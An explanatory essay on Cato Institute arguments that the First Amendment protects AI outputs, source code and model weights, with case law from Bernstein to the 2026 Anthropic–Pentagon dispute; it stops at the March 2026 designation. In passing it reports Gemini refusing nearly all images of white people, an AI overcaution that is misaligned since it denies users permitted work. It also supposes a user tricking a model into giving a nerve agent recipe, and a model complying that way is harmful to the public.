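# The Cato Institute's argument that the First Amendment protects AI outputs and model code

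## What Cato's scholars have argued since 2023

The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington. Its scholars argue that government rules on generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or code in response to a request, endanger free expression. Some also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much of this software's output, along with companies' design choices. Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy at Cato, has argued against broad AI regulation since 2023, mostly in statements to Congress. David Inserra, Cato's fellow for free expression and technology, published a briefing paper on AI rules and speech in July 2024. Cato has also filed a court brief supporting the AI company Anthropic.

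Cato's scholars make three claims in this work that readers easily confuse. The policy claim is that regulation is unwise because it burdens useful speech and slows invention. The existing-law claim is that the law of fraud, defamation and elections already covers the harms people fear from AI, so legislators have little reason to write more. The constitutional claim is that the First Amendment would bar the regulation even if it were wise and needed. If they are right about this, courts will strike down the regulation even if legislators find the policy claim unconvincing and pass it.

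### The constitutional background

The First Amendment bars Congress from passing laws that abridge free speech or a free press. Courts apply the same rule to the states and to government officials generally, but not to private companies. A company can therefore build a chatbot that refuses questions about abortion without violating the Constitution, though a law requiring the refusal would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

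At a September 2026 panel on AI and speech (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026), the moderator, journalist Cristiano Lima-Strong, quoted his wife's response to the topic: "But it's not people?" Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, answered that AI systems give people information and sometimes viewpoints, and that people in government will want to control both. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*. He writes that AI is not human, but a restriction on it may also restrict the humans who write with it or read what it produces.

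How closely a court examines a law depends on what the law targets. A state law requiring chatbots to shut out children after midnight, whatever the conversation was about, would probably count as content-neutral. A court would then apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show an important interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. A ban on chatbots discussing elections would be content-based because it would restrict speech based on its subject. It would face strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A ban on chatbots criticizing the governor would be viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses, and courts almost never permit that.

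Advocates sometimes blur these levels. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, tells readers that any restriction on the expressive use of AI must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. This is right for content-based laws but overstates the protection against content-neutral ones, and much AI legislation at least aims to be content-neutral.

Courts are especially suspicious of rules that impose prior restraints or compel speech. A prior restraint forbids speech, or requires official permission for it, before it happens, and courts presume such rules unconstitutional. Even people who want tight control of AI take this obstacle seriously. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which sets out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI, calls the classification of AI research "a classic prior restraint." Compelled speech is speech that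 the government orders someone to make. In *AI & the First Amendment*, a presentation to Kentucky legislators, John Coleman (2026) listed the ban on compelled speech among the protections that bear on AI, along with the right to receive information. The ban has limits, and the government can often make sellers disclose plain facts about their products, such as the ingredients in food.

The First Amendment gives some speech less protection, or none. FIRE's list of exceptions includes incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, fraud, defamation and speech integral to a crime, and FIRE says the same exceptions should apply when someone uses AI. A libelous statement is still libel if someone used ChatGPT to write it. Commercial advertising has some protection but less than political speech, so the government can punish a seller for lying about a mattress.

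### Huddleston on elections and existing law

In a written statement to the Senate on AI in election campaigns in September 2023, Huddleston noted that truth-in-advertising rules don't cover political ads, so current law allows a campaign ad to be false. Because the First Amendment protects political speech, she wrote, the government can intervene only in narrowly tailored ways and for a compelling interest. This summary of strict scrutiny is the clearest constitutional passage in her statements to Congress.

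The passage also makes a modest claim. A campaign's ad is the campaign's own speech whether or not it was made with AI, so Huddleston did not have to show that AI output is speech in its own right, let alone that a model's code is. She asked policymakers to consider how regulation would affect free speech and the uses of AI that people already rely on, but she did not call any bill unconstitutional.

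Most of the statement makes the policy claim, focusing on how broadly AI can be defined. Campaigns might use AI to translate an ad, add subtitles for people with disabilities, clean up a disrupted shot or spell-check a script. None of these uses deceives anyone, but many proposed definitions would require an AI label for some or all of them. A label that appears on both honest and dishonest ads doesn't help viewers tell them apart. Huddleston expected voters to grow warier on their own, until deepfakes became about as troublesome as spam. She argued that any new rule should address a specific application and a harm that existing law misses, and she warned against "problematic licensure regimes."

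Huddleston (2023) returned to the subject at a Senate forum on AI and elections on November 8, 2023. She said that before regulating, legislators should establish where the harm occurs and whether the law already addresses it. She argued that the harm often comes from a bad actor and not from the tool, and that the law may already punish the act. She also came closer to the doctrine of compelled speech than she had in September, asking policymakers to consider whether their requirements would interfere with speech "either by silencing or requiring" it. A mandatory AI label is a plain example of required speech, but her objection to labels was again mainly practical. She argued that people will stop reading warnings if a photo filter or a GIF is enough to trigger one.

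In both statements, Huddleston cited with approval Google's decision to require disclosure of AI in political ads. Her position is consistent because Google, as a private company, can impose requirements on its advertisers that Congress perhaps cannot. If one platform's rule works badly, another can try a different one.

The existing-law claim is weaker for election deepfakes than it first looks. Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage a person's reputation, and a candidate who sues must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The maker of a deepfake usually knows it is false, but the thousands of people who pass it on may not, and a judgment arrives long after the votes are in. A fake recording in which a candidate announces her withdrawal the night before polling day might greatly affect the result while doing little harm to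 her reputation. Huddleston's test rules out the broad label but leaves room for a narrow law against that sort of fake, if no election rule already covers it.

In a separate statement on AI transparency rules, Huddleston made no First Amendment argument, although compelled speech would have been the obvious one to use against mandatory disclosure. She argued that the rules would also cover search engines and spell-checkers, cost money and tire out consumers, and that the government should not act as a "user interface designer." She preferred what policy scholars call soft law, meaning voluntary standards and best practices that companies, officials and interest groups work out together. But she accepted regulation aimed at specific harms that are certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible, an exception that an absolute constitutional objection would not allow.

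In her House testimony of March 2024, Huddleston criticized President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for national security emergencies, to make developers of high-risk AI products notify the government and submit to "red teaming," in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Huddleston objected that this replaced a tradition of light regulation with a system of permissions, and that the president had made a decision that belonged to Congress. She said even people who liked the policy should worry about the method, since a later president with other views would inherit the power. She allowed that Congress might create a similar regime itself. She disliked that prospect but did not argue that the First Amendment would prevent it. She mentioned speech only once, in a list of possible concerns about bills then pending.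 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The law of the horse

Huddleston gave the existing-law claim its fullest theory in a 2025 law review article. The theory comes from Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, who told a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject should perhaps not exist. He observed that many court cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, kicks, veterinary care and prizes at shows, but that a course on "the law of the horse" would be shallow and would miss the principles that explain those cases. He thought students should study contracts to understand horse sales and torts to understand kicks, and that the same was true of computer law. He also warned lawmakers that they understood the new networks poorly, and that a legal system that struggled with old technology was unlikely to fit rules well to technology that kept changing.

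Huddleston (2025) argues in *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra* that most worries about AI and free expression repeat the debates of the 1990s, and that existing frameworks can and should resolve them. She would reserve specialized law for cases where AI raises a truly novel question or where existing frameworks prevent citizens from fully using AI to exercise their freedom of expression. The second exception would justify only new laws that free AI-assisted speech, not ones that restrict it.

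Easterbrook's horse argument gives only limited support to the constitutional claim. If AI needs no special law, it needs no special immunity either. AI companies are then subject to the same rules of negligence, fraud and product liability as anyone else, and to the same exceptions to the First Amendment. A judge who accepts the argument would use the usual tests but would still have to decide the result.

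Not everyone accepts that the usual tests are enough. In a well-known 1999 reply, Lawrence Lessig argued that software constrains what people can do online much as law does, and that a lawyer who studied only the traditional subjects would miss this. Sunstein's view is closer to Huddleston's. He, too, describes much of free speech law on AI as "the law of the horse," meaning established principles in a new setting, but he thinks imaginable cases raise questions those principles have not answered, including whether AI as such has constitutional rights. Whether the usual tests are enough therefore depends largely on how many current disputes fall within Huddleston's exception for truly novel questions.

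### Inserra on the market for AI tools

In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, published on July 16, 2024, David Inserra (2024) made speech central to Cato's case, where it had been peripheral. The paper carries Cato's usual notice that the views are the author's and not the institute's, so attributing the argument to Cato is partly a convenience. Inserra began with his concerns about companies. Google's Gemini had recently refused almost every request for images of white people, even historical ones, and he blamed Google for putting ideology ahead of accuracy. He also cited a study by the Future of Free Speech, an advocacy and research organization, which found that providers of generative AI had mostly chosen "a sanitized model straight away." He did not conclude that the government should make providers more open, and he repeated several times that private companies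 have every right to build products that reflect their own views and biases.

Inserra's remedy is competition. Social media platforms have network effects: each user benefits from the presence of others, so an unhappy user who leaves loses an audience. Chatbot users can switch providers in a few clicks without that loss. Inserra infers that restrictive policies will not last as long at the big AI firms as they have on social media. Demand for alternatives grows as the leading products become more restrictive.

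Being able to switch providers easily does little for users unless the providers differ, and the study Inserra cites suggests that in early 2024 the big ones were restrictive in similar ways. He answers that new companies will enter the market to serve neglected users, and he expects that soon everyone could have a personalized AI that fits their values. But an assistant that is tailored to someone's history and tastes is harder to replace than a chatbot that has no information about its user, even without network effects. The market argument is strongest for simple question-and-answer tools, which is what most people were using when he wrote.

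This reliance on new entrants explains why Inserra regards government as the greatest threat. He describes two ways regulation harms expression. First, compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, and large companies sometimes welcome rules they can afford and newcomers cannot. The established firms then keep their position, and AI tools that might have tolerated a wider range of opinion never appear. His chief example of such a rule is the licensing plan of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Second, officials press developers to suppress what those officials regard as misinformation or hate speech, or to align their systems with particular values, leaving people with other views without tools that serve them.

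Inserra's evidence for the market route is Europe, which he says has crushed its technology sector with regulation. Only 3 of the 50 largest technology companies are European Union firms. That figure shows a gap but doesn't establish its cause. The EU's AI Act had only just passed when he wrote, and American companies dominated the industry well before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Even if he is right about the cause, harm by this route is rarely a First Amendment violation. Newspapers pay taxes and obey labor law, and a general business rule does not become censorship because it leaves fewer newspapers in print. A law that singled out publishers or required them to get a license to publish would raise First Amendment concerns.

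Regulating content raises constitutional questions more directly, and here Inserra makes the paper's only constitutional claim about AI regulation. He writes, in half a sentence, that explicit viewpoint rules in the United States "could raise constitutional issues," which is an understatement given how courts treat viewpoint discrimination. He then turns to pressure that falls short of law. Google's paper on Gemini cited Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that a number of governments signed in Britain in 2023. Inserra thinks such documents may already influence companies the way an explicit rule would. He also cites the "Brussels effect," the tendency of EU law to shape what American companies build when they want to sell in Europe.

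The First Amendment offers only limited help against any of this. It does not bind the European Union. It forbids American officials to coerce private companies into suppressing speech, but officials may try to persuade them, and a company that cites a government document in a safety paper may simply agree with it. Three weeks before Inserra's paper appeared, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a suit over federal pressure on social media companies, lacked standing to sue because they had not shown an injury traceable to the officials they sued.

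Inserra concedes that firms should certainly stop their systems from producing content that poses true safety risks, "such as malware or instructions for bioweapons," a point that critics of Cato's position could use. He means that companies have a moral duty to do this. He does not say whether a legislature could make that duty law, which is where a constitutional theory would have to draw a line. Elsewhere he accepts that some uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, justify extreme caution, but he argues that most applications, especially expressive ones, should be treated as "innocent until proven guilty." He would rely on existing law, which already covers scams that use AI, and on competition, third-party certification and public education. He also wants Congress to override the growing number of state AI laws.

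### The claims in 2026

Constitutional language has since become more common at Cato, though not in everything its scholars write. In March 2026 Kevin Frazier, an adjunct research fellow, attacked a proposal in Minnesota to remove AI from the free speech protection of the state constitution. In the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026) release on the proposal, he argued mainly on civic grounds that the more the law shapes daily life, the less practice Americans get in governing themselves. A state amendment could not reduce federal protection, so the proposal would matter most if federal courts decided that the First Amendment does not cover AI output. In April Inserra wrote in a *Cato Expert* release on Colorado's AI law that rules punishing disfavored speech give the government control over what people read and create.

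In October, Juan Londoño (2026) warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts "constitutionally protected expression at risk." Londoño assumes that AI companies' work includes protected expression, which Inserra had barely raised as a legal question in 2024. Huddleston's emphasis has changed less, and a month before Londoño's piece, *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston 2026) still argued on policy grounds that better solutions exist that balance the risks without shutting down innovation.

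The argument that computer code is speech has a different origin. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* attributes it to critics of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, who extended it from code to model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Huddleston's statements to Congress do not cite *Bernstein*, the 1990s encryption case that the argument usually relies on, and Inserra's briefing paper cites no case on code as speech. The abstract of Huddleston's 2025 article refers generally to existing free speech frameworks and does not mention code.

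## Whether model code and weights are speech

The slogan "code is speech" comes from a 1990s fight over encryption. The case people usually cite for it is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Other appeals courts later agreed that code can be speech, though one of them upheld a ban on posting a program. None of these cases involved AI, and the judges' reasons for protecting code fit some parts of an AI model much better than others.

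### Bernstein and the export license

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised Snuffle, an encryption method that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. He described Snuffle in a mathematical paper and two programs in the C language, and later wrote out the programs as step-by-step instructions in English. He wanted to publish this work and discuss it at conferences and in classes. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to "export" the paper, the programs or the instructions. The rules also required him to register as an arms dealer, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a page by EFF, the digital rights group that represented him.

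The Commerce Department took over the licensing of civilian encryption in 1996. Under its rules, posting encryption code on the internet counted as export if foreigners could reach it. An author could print the code in a book without a license but needed one to put the same text on a floppy disk. Officials asked only whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not go to court.

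A three-judge panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. In her opinion, Judge Betty Fletcher first considered whether source code is expression. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read. A computer can't run it until another program, called a compiler, translates it into the ones and zeros of object code. Cryptographers had told the court that they use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. Fletcher compared this to the way mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs.

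The government answered that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without informing anyone. Fletcher replied that expression doesn't lose its protection merely because it contains "one drop" of function. She wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give officials the power to license speech.

Once the panel had decided that Snuffle's source code was expression, the license requirement was a prior restraint. Supreme Court precedent allows some licensing of speech if the official must decide within a short fixed time, a court can review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case. The export rules failed this test. A referral to the president could make the 90-day limit meaningless, and applicants could not challenge decisions in court. The rules' vague standard also let officials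 refuse almost anyone.

Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow, writing that the panel did not hold all software to be expressive and that "Much of it surely is not." The holding covered encryption source code as cryptographers use it. The panel did not decide whether object code is speech, or whether strict or intermediate scrutiny would apply to a rule that was not a prior restraint. A licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and prompt court review might therefore have survived.

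Even within the panel, support for the broader idea was limited. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but accepted that source code also controls computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that role. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, reasoning that encryption source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code.

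On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger group never decided the case. A withdrawn opinion binds no court, including the one that issued it, so courts are free to reject the argument that *Bernstein* established a right to publish code. Judges can still adopt Fletcher's reasoning if they find it persuasive, and several have cited it.

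### From Junger to the 3D-printed gun

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is firmer authority because it is still in force. Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but said he would need a license to export an electronic copy containing the controlled code. The trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that the code's function overshadowed its expression.

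The appeals court reversed. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court held that a program's function should not decide whether the First Amendment applies, but becomes relevant when a court weighs the government's reasons for a rule. It pointed to intermediate scrutiny and said that national security could outweigh the interest in free speech, but that the government had to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. The export rules had just changed, so the court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether they met that test.

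The Second Circuit, in New York, applied the test the following year in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Movie studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them, and a program called DeCSS broke the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on the magazine's website. The studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing tools for getting around such protection. They won an order barring Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it in order to spread it.

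The Second Circuit agreed with Corley that the program was speech, because a programmer who read it could learn something from it. But it rejected his comparison to a recipe, because a recipe has no effect until a cook reads it, understands it and decides to act, while a program can produce its result at the click of a mouse. The court treated the law as content-neutral because it targeted what DeCSS made computers do, not what the code might teach a reader. The court compared this to banning skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would not be censorship even if some of the keys had slogans engraved on them.

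The ban passed intermediate scrutiny. The government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorized access to movies. Anyone in the world could copy DeCSS once it was online, and Corley's side had proposed no narrower restriction that would stop this.

The opinion also discussed an earlier case about a program that gave currency traders buy and sell signals. Its makers had told customers to follow the signals mechanically. The same court had ruled that the program, sold in this way, did not produce protected speech, so the government could require its makers to register as trading advisers. In *Corley* the judges used the case to distinguish a programmer's possible audiences. A programmer's communication to a computer is never protected, the program's output to its user may or may not be, and code that informs another programmer can be speech.

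The newest appeals ruling is less favorable to people who publish code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, offers files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use." The company had not explained what its many kinds of files expressed, and it had turned down the trial judge's offer to let it add the missing facts. It therefore lost before any court weighed New Jersey's reasons for the law.

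Commentators disagreed about which side the ruling helped. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling raised tech companies' chances of winning protection for their code by confirming that such protection exists. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, called the ruling "a new obstacle." The obstacle seems more important than the confirmation, since other appeals courts had already accepted that code could be speech and the Third Circuit now wants specific facts showing that it is. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more."

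### Three things people call model code

People who argue that a model's code is speech may mean the research behind it, the source code that trains and runs it, or its weights.

The research is the easiest to recognize as speech. A paper that explains a new training method in English and equations is scientific speech, as Bernstein's paper on Snuffle was. Mark and Scher want the government to be able to classify dangerous AI research, but they accept that it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government has rarely tried to stop a publication on grounds like these. In 1979 it persuaded a trial judge to block a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar information.

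Source code for AI also fits the cases well. Training code feeds examples to a model and adjusts its weights, and inference code uses the finished weights to turn a request into an output. Engineers write both in ordinary programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them to students. Someone who wants to publish this code is in much the same position as Junger. Under *Corley*, a legislature could still regulate what the code does when it runs, if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny.

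Weights are the hard case, and a toy text generator shows why. Suppose its inference code turns the prompt "the cat" into the numbers 1 and 2. Training has produced two weights for each of three words: 0.8 and −0.3 for "sat," −1.1 and 0.4 for "slept," and 0.5 and −0.9 for "barked." The code multiplies each word's first weight by 1 and its second by 2, then adds the results. "Sat" scores 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. "Slept" scores −0.3 and "barked" −1.3, so the program prints "sat," the word with the highest score.

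A programmer could read the code for this generator and explain the method to someone else. Someone who saw only the six numbers would learn nothing about cats from them. Because there are only six, a patient person who also had the code could work out what each one does. A real model has billions, and no one can find out what text it will produce by reading them. Yet when this generator's code runs with its six numbers, it produces an English word. Weights therefore can't be read the way a message from one person to another can. Their main use, though, is to produce text that people read, and neither DeCSS nor the gun files had a comparable use.

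### The dispute over publishing weights

In 2024 the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and some academics warned the government that restricting the publication of weights might violate the First Amendment, citing the source code cases. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein replied that those cases support the opposite conclusion. Courts protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to one another. He argues that weights serve as instructions to a machine, and that even a skilled engineer can't learn what they mean without running the model or analyzing it by computer.

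Defenders of a right to publish weights might argue that giving people a model is the best way to show them how it works. Rozenshtein responds with an example that the legal scholar Orin Kerr used to criticize *Junger*. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but if that makes the padlock speech, then everything is speech, because any object conveys information about itself. The same reasoning would extend to bank robbery, since robbing a bank would be an excellent way to teach someone how to do it.

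Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if no one can read the game's object code. He thinks this exception will rarely matter, because most people use chatbots over the internet and never need the weights. Second, the First Amendment would apply when someone releases weights to express a view, such as opposition to AI regulation, but the government could still restrict that release under intermediate scrutiny.

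Rozenshtein goes further than the cases allow when he writes that code is speech only where its expressive function outweighs its functional role. The trial judge in *Junger* took a similar view, and the Sixth Circuit reversed him for it. But Rozenshtein's argument that weights aren't speech doesn't depend on this rule. The *Corley* court asked whether instructions convey information that a person can comprehend, and it is hard to show that a bare file of weights meets even that lower standard.

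He also makes too little allowance for science. Suppose a researcher posts a small model's weights with a paper so that colleagues can check her account of how it does arithmetic. Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* listed the chance to compile and test code among the reasons cryptographers publish source code. The researcher could also point to the "actual or intended expressive use" that the Third Circuit looks for. A company that releases weights so that customers can build products would have more trouble showing such use. The padlock argument is strong against a general right to publish weights, but it doesn't settle the researcher's case.

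Three months after Rozenshtein's article, Lawfare published nearly the opposite view. Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes an AI system's algorithms from its weights. He argues that algorithms are instructions, which courts usually let the government regulate under intermediate scrutiny. Weights, in his account, are data, and in a language model they encode a huge body of human speech that people selected and arranged so that the model would represent the world in a certain way. Because the Supreme Court protects people who compile other people's speech, Paradis infers that a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny.

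He argues that weights can be protected even though no one can read them. No one can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable either, and the speech they carry is still protected. Courts also protect instrumental music, which states no particular idea. He thinks weights do carry a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

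The comparison to a compact disc is weaker than it first appears. A disc stores a particular recording that any player will reproduce, but a language model's weights don't store a particular message and can produce essays on both sides of a question. Paradis concedes that models are much more abstract than a recording, but he sees no reason in existing law for this to matter. *Corley* provides one, because a court will find it easier to conclude that a law regulates only what a file does if the people who publish the file can't say what it communicates to anyone.

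Paradis's line between data and instructions doesn't settle the question either. The *Corley* court compared DeCSS to the combination of a safe. A combination is only a few numbers, so it is data in his sense, but a court could easily treat a ban on selling stolen combinations as a ban on opening safes.

Paradis's argument is stronger against a law that targets the views in a model. He describes Chinese audits that examine a model's training data and test the model's answers to see whether it expresses the right ideas. An American law that banned a model's weights because the model leaned left would be viewpoint discrimination, even though people can't read the weights. His argument is weaker against a law that applies to all models above a certain training cost. Such a law might still burden developers' editorial choices, but it wouldn't depend on what those choices were.

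Mark and Scher reverse Paradis's ranking. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably not the weights. They compare this mix to the plans of a skyscraper, in which some parts express an architect's ideas and others only keep the building up. They add that algorithms a company treats as its property may raise different concerns from code that an academic wants to share. This is a sensible reading of *Bernstein*, which relied heavily on evidence about how scholars communicate.

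Mark and Scher make two mistakes about the case, however. They describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws, but it was a method of encrypting messages. They also write that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected, and then compare weights to object code. The panel left open whether object code is protected, and the *Corley* court later accepted evidence that experienced programmers can and do read it. The comparison therefore supports their conclusion about weights less than they think, but that conclusion still has support in the cases because weights are much harder to read than object code.

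In June 2026 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said that defenders of AI development must get beyond "code is speech." The case law supports his point, since Corley persuaded a court that his code was speech and still had to take it down. A developer who won the same point about weights would then face the government's argument that a dangerous model, once online, can spread worldwide and can't be recalled. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument about pirated movies.

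The *Corley* court treated a program differently from a recipe because a program can act without anyone having to understand it. This reasoning gives developers a better argument, since it applies to some dangers from AI and not to others. If a state restricts weights because software agents running on them can break into a power grid, the harm may occur without anyone reading the output, and *Corley* fits closely. If it restricts them because the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the harm occurs only after a person reads the explanation and acts on it, as with a recipe. SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, covered both cyberattacks and chemical weapons. When the government restricts weights because of what the output tells people, as in the nerve agent example, the constitutional question depends largely on whether that output is protected speech.

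## Whether AI outputs are anyone's protected speech

Chatbots have no settled constitutional rights of their own. Legal scholars Toni Massaro and Helen Norton suggested in 2016 that nothing in existing law rules out such rights for sufficiently complex systems. Peter Salib answers in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that current law gives free speech rights only to humans, specifically people in the United States and US citizens abroad.

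Anyone who wants outputs protected therefore has to name a person whose rights a restriction would violate. That person could be the user who asks for the output, the developer who trained the system, or the listener who receives the output. In a chat, the user and the listener are usually the same person, but the right to speak and the right to receive information protect different things.

### The user

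Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a birthday poem for his mother. He tells it about her garden, rejects two drafts, rewrites the last verse and reads the poem aloud at her party. The poem is his speech, much as a senator's address is the senator's speech even if an aide wrote it. Sunstein's point about people who write with AI applies here, because a ban on the poem would restrict the man.

Salib objects that people usually prompt a chatbot to get something they don't already have. If a man asks a friend why his knee hurts, the friend's answer isn't the man's speech, and Salib sees no reason to treat a chatbot's answer differently.

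The objection holds for the knee but not for the poem, because the man adopted the poem's words as his own. A law that punished people for publishing AI-made political satire would restrict the publishers' speech, whether or not the satire was protected speech when the system generated it. The user theory is weaker against a rule that stops developers from letting a system write satire at all, because the user hasn't said anything yet and can complain only that the state has taken away a tool. Salib accepts that AI systems are useful tools for speech, for example as editors and proofreaders, but argues that courts review rules on tools more leniently than rules on speech itself.

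### The developer

In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games, because their makers use them to communicate ideas. Legal scholars soon extended the point to other software. Stuart Benjamin argued in 2013 that search results communicate a programmer's view of which websites are worth reading. In 2019 Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued that a bot's output remains protected even when it is only loosely linked to the bot's creator.

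Cato's argument relies on editorial discretion, the right of a publisher or platform to choose what it presents and how. In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2026) says developers exercise this discretion when they select training data, decide how much weight to give different kinds of information, and restrict what the model will produce. He calls these decisions "functionally identical" to those of a newspaper's editorial board.

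Inserra relies on two Supreme Court cases. One is *Hurley* (1995), in which Massachusetts courts had ordered the private organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade to admit an Irish American gay, lesbian and bisexual group. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The organizers admitted almost anyone and had no single message, but the Court held that they could still decide which messages their parade would carry. Inserra infers that a developer keeps its First Amendment protection even though its model combines many voices.

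*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles other people's posts into a feed under its own standards. Inserra writes that the decision "rebuffed" the two laws, which slightly overstates the ruling. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online and apply no content standards.

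Neither case closely matches a chatbot. The parade organizers knew which group they were turning away, but a developer sets general policies and rarely sees a reply before the user does. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, raised a similar issue in a separate concurrence. She wrote that the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts that support a certain candidate, even if they use an algorithm to find and delete most of them. But she asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool determine what is hateful. She left that question open.

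A developer can fall on either side of her line, depending on the output. A company that trains a model never to write sexual stories about real people has made a decision that the model carries out. The same company probably hasn't decided what its model should tell a man with a sore knee, except that the answer should be accurate and polite.

Salib relies more on this gap than Barrett did. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state, wanted to say something about how ordinary people come to do evil. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot want it to be able to say almost anything, including things they have never considered and opinions they would reject. Salib's "mundane proof" is a chatbot's answer to the question "What is your favorite number?", since there are infinitely many possible answers and few would match the programmers'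 own. He adds that developers don't write a model's weights by hand and can't reliably predict what it will say, and he thinks they have no more claim to its words than parents have to their child's.

In a 2025 *Stanford Law Review* article, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that speech requires "speech certainty," meaning that a speaker must know what he has said when he says it. A developer who can't predict what a chatbot will say, and learns what it said only by reading the logs, if at all, fails this test. The rule may be too strict. Eighteenth-century publishers sold dice games that assembled a minuet from numbered measures. The composer didn't know which minuet a player would roll, but a court would surely treat the game as expression. Austin and Levy could answer that the composer wrote every measure, while the developer of a language model doesn't write its sentences.

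Defenders of the editorial theory reject the requirement of a human choice behind each output. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) calls this requirement "wrong as a matter of law and unworkable in practice." He argues that the company makes its expressive choices earlier, when it picks training data, sets goals for the model's behavior and builds guardrails.

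That reply works well for refusals and for a slant the company intended, but badly for outputs the company tried to prevent. If a user tricks a model into giving a nerve agent recipe that its developer trained it to withhold, the developer can't easily claim the recipe as its own message. A company that says every output is its speech will also find it harder to deny responsibility when one of them is libelous.

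### Cato's brief and the Anthropic case

Cato presented the developer theory to a court in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

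On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to give in. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. Congress had created the label for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the government had never before applied it to an American company.

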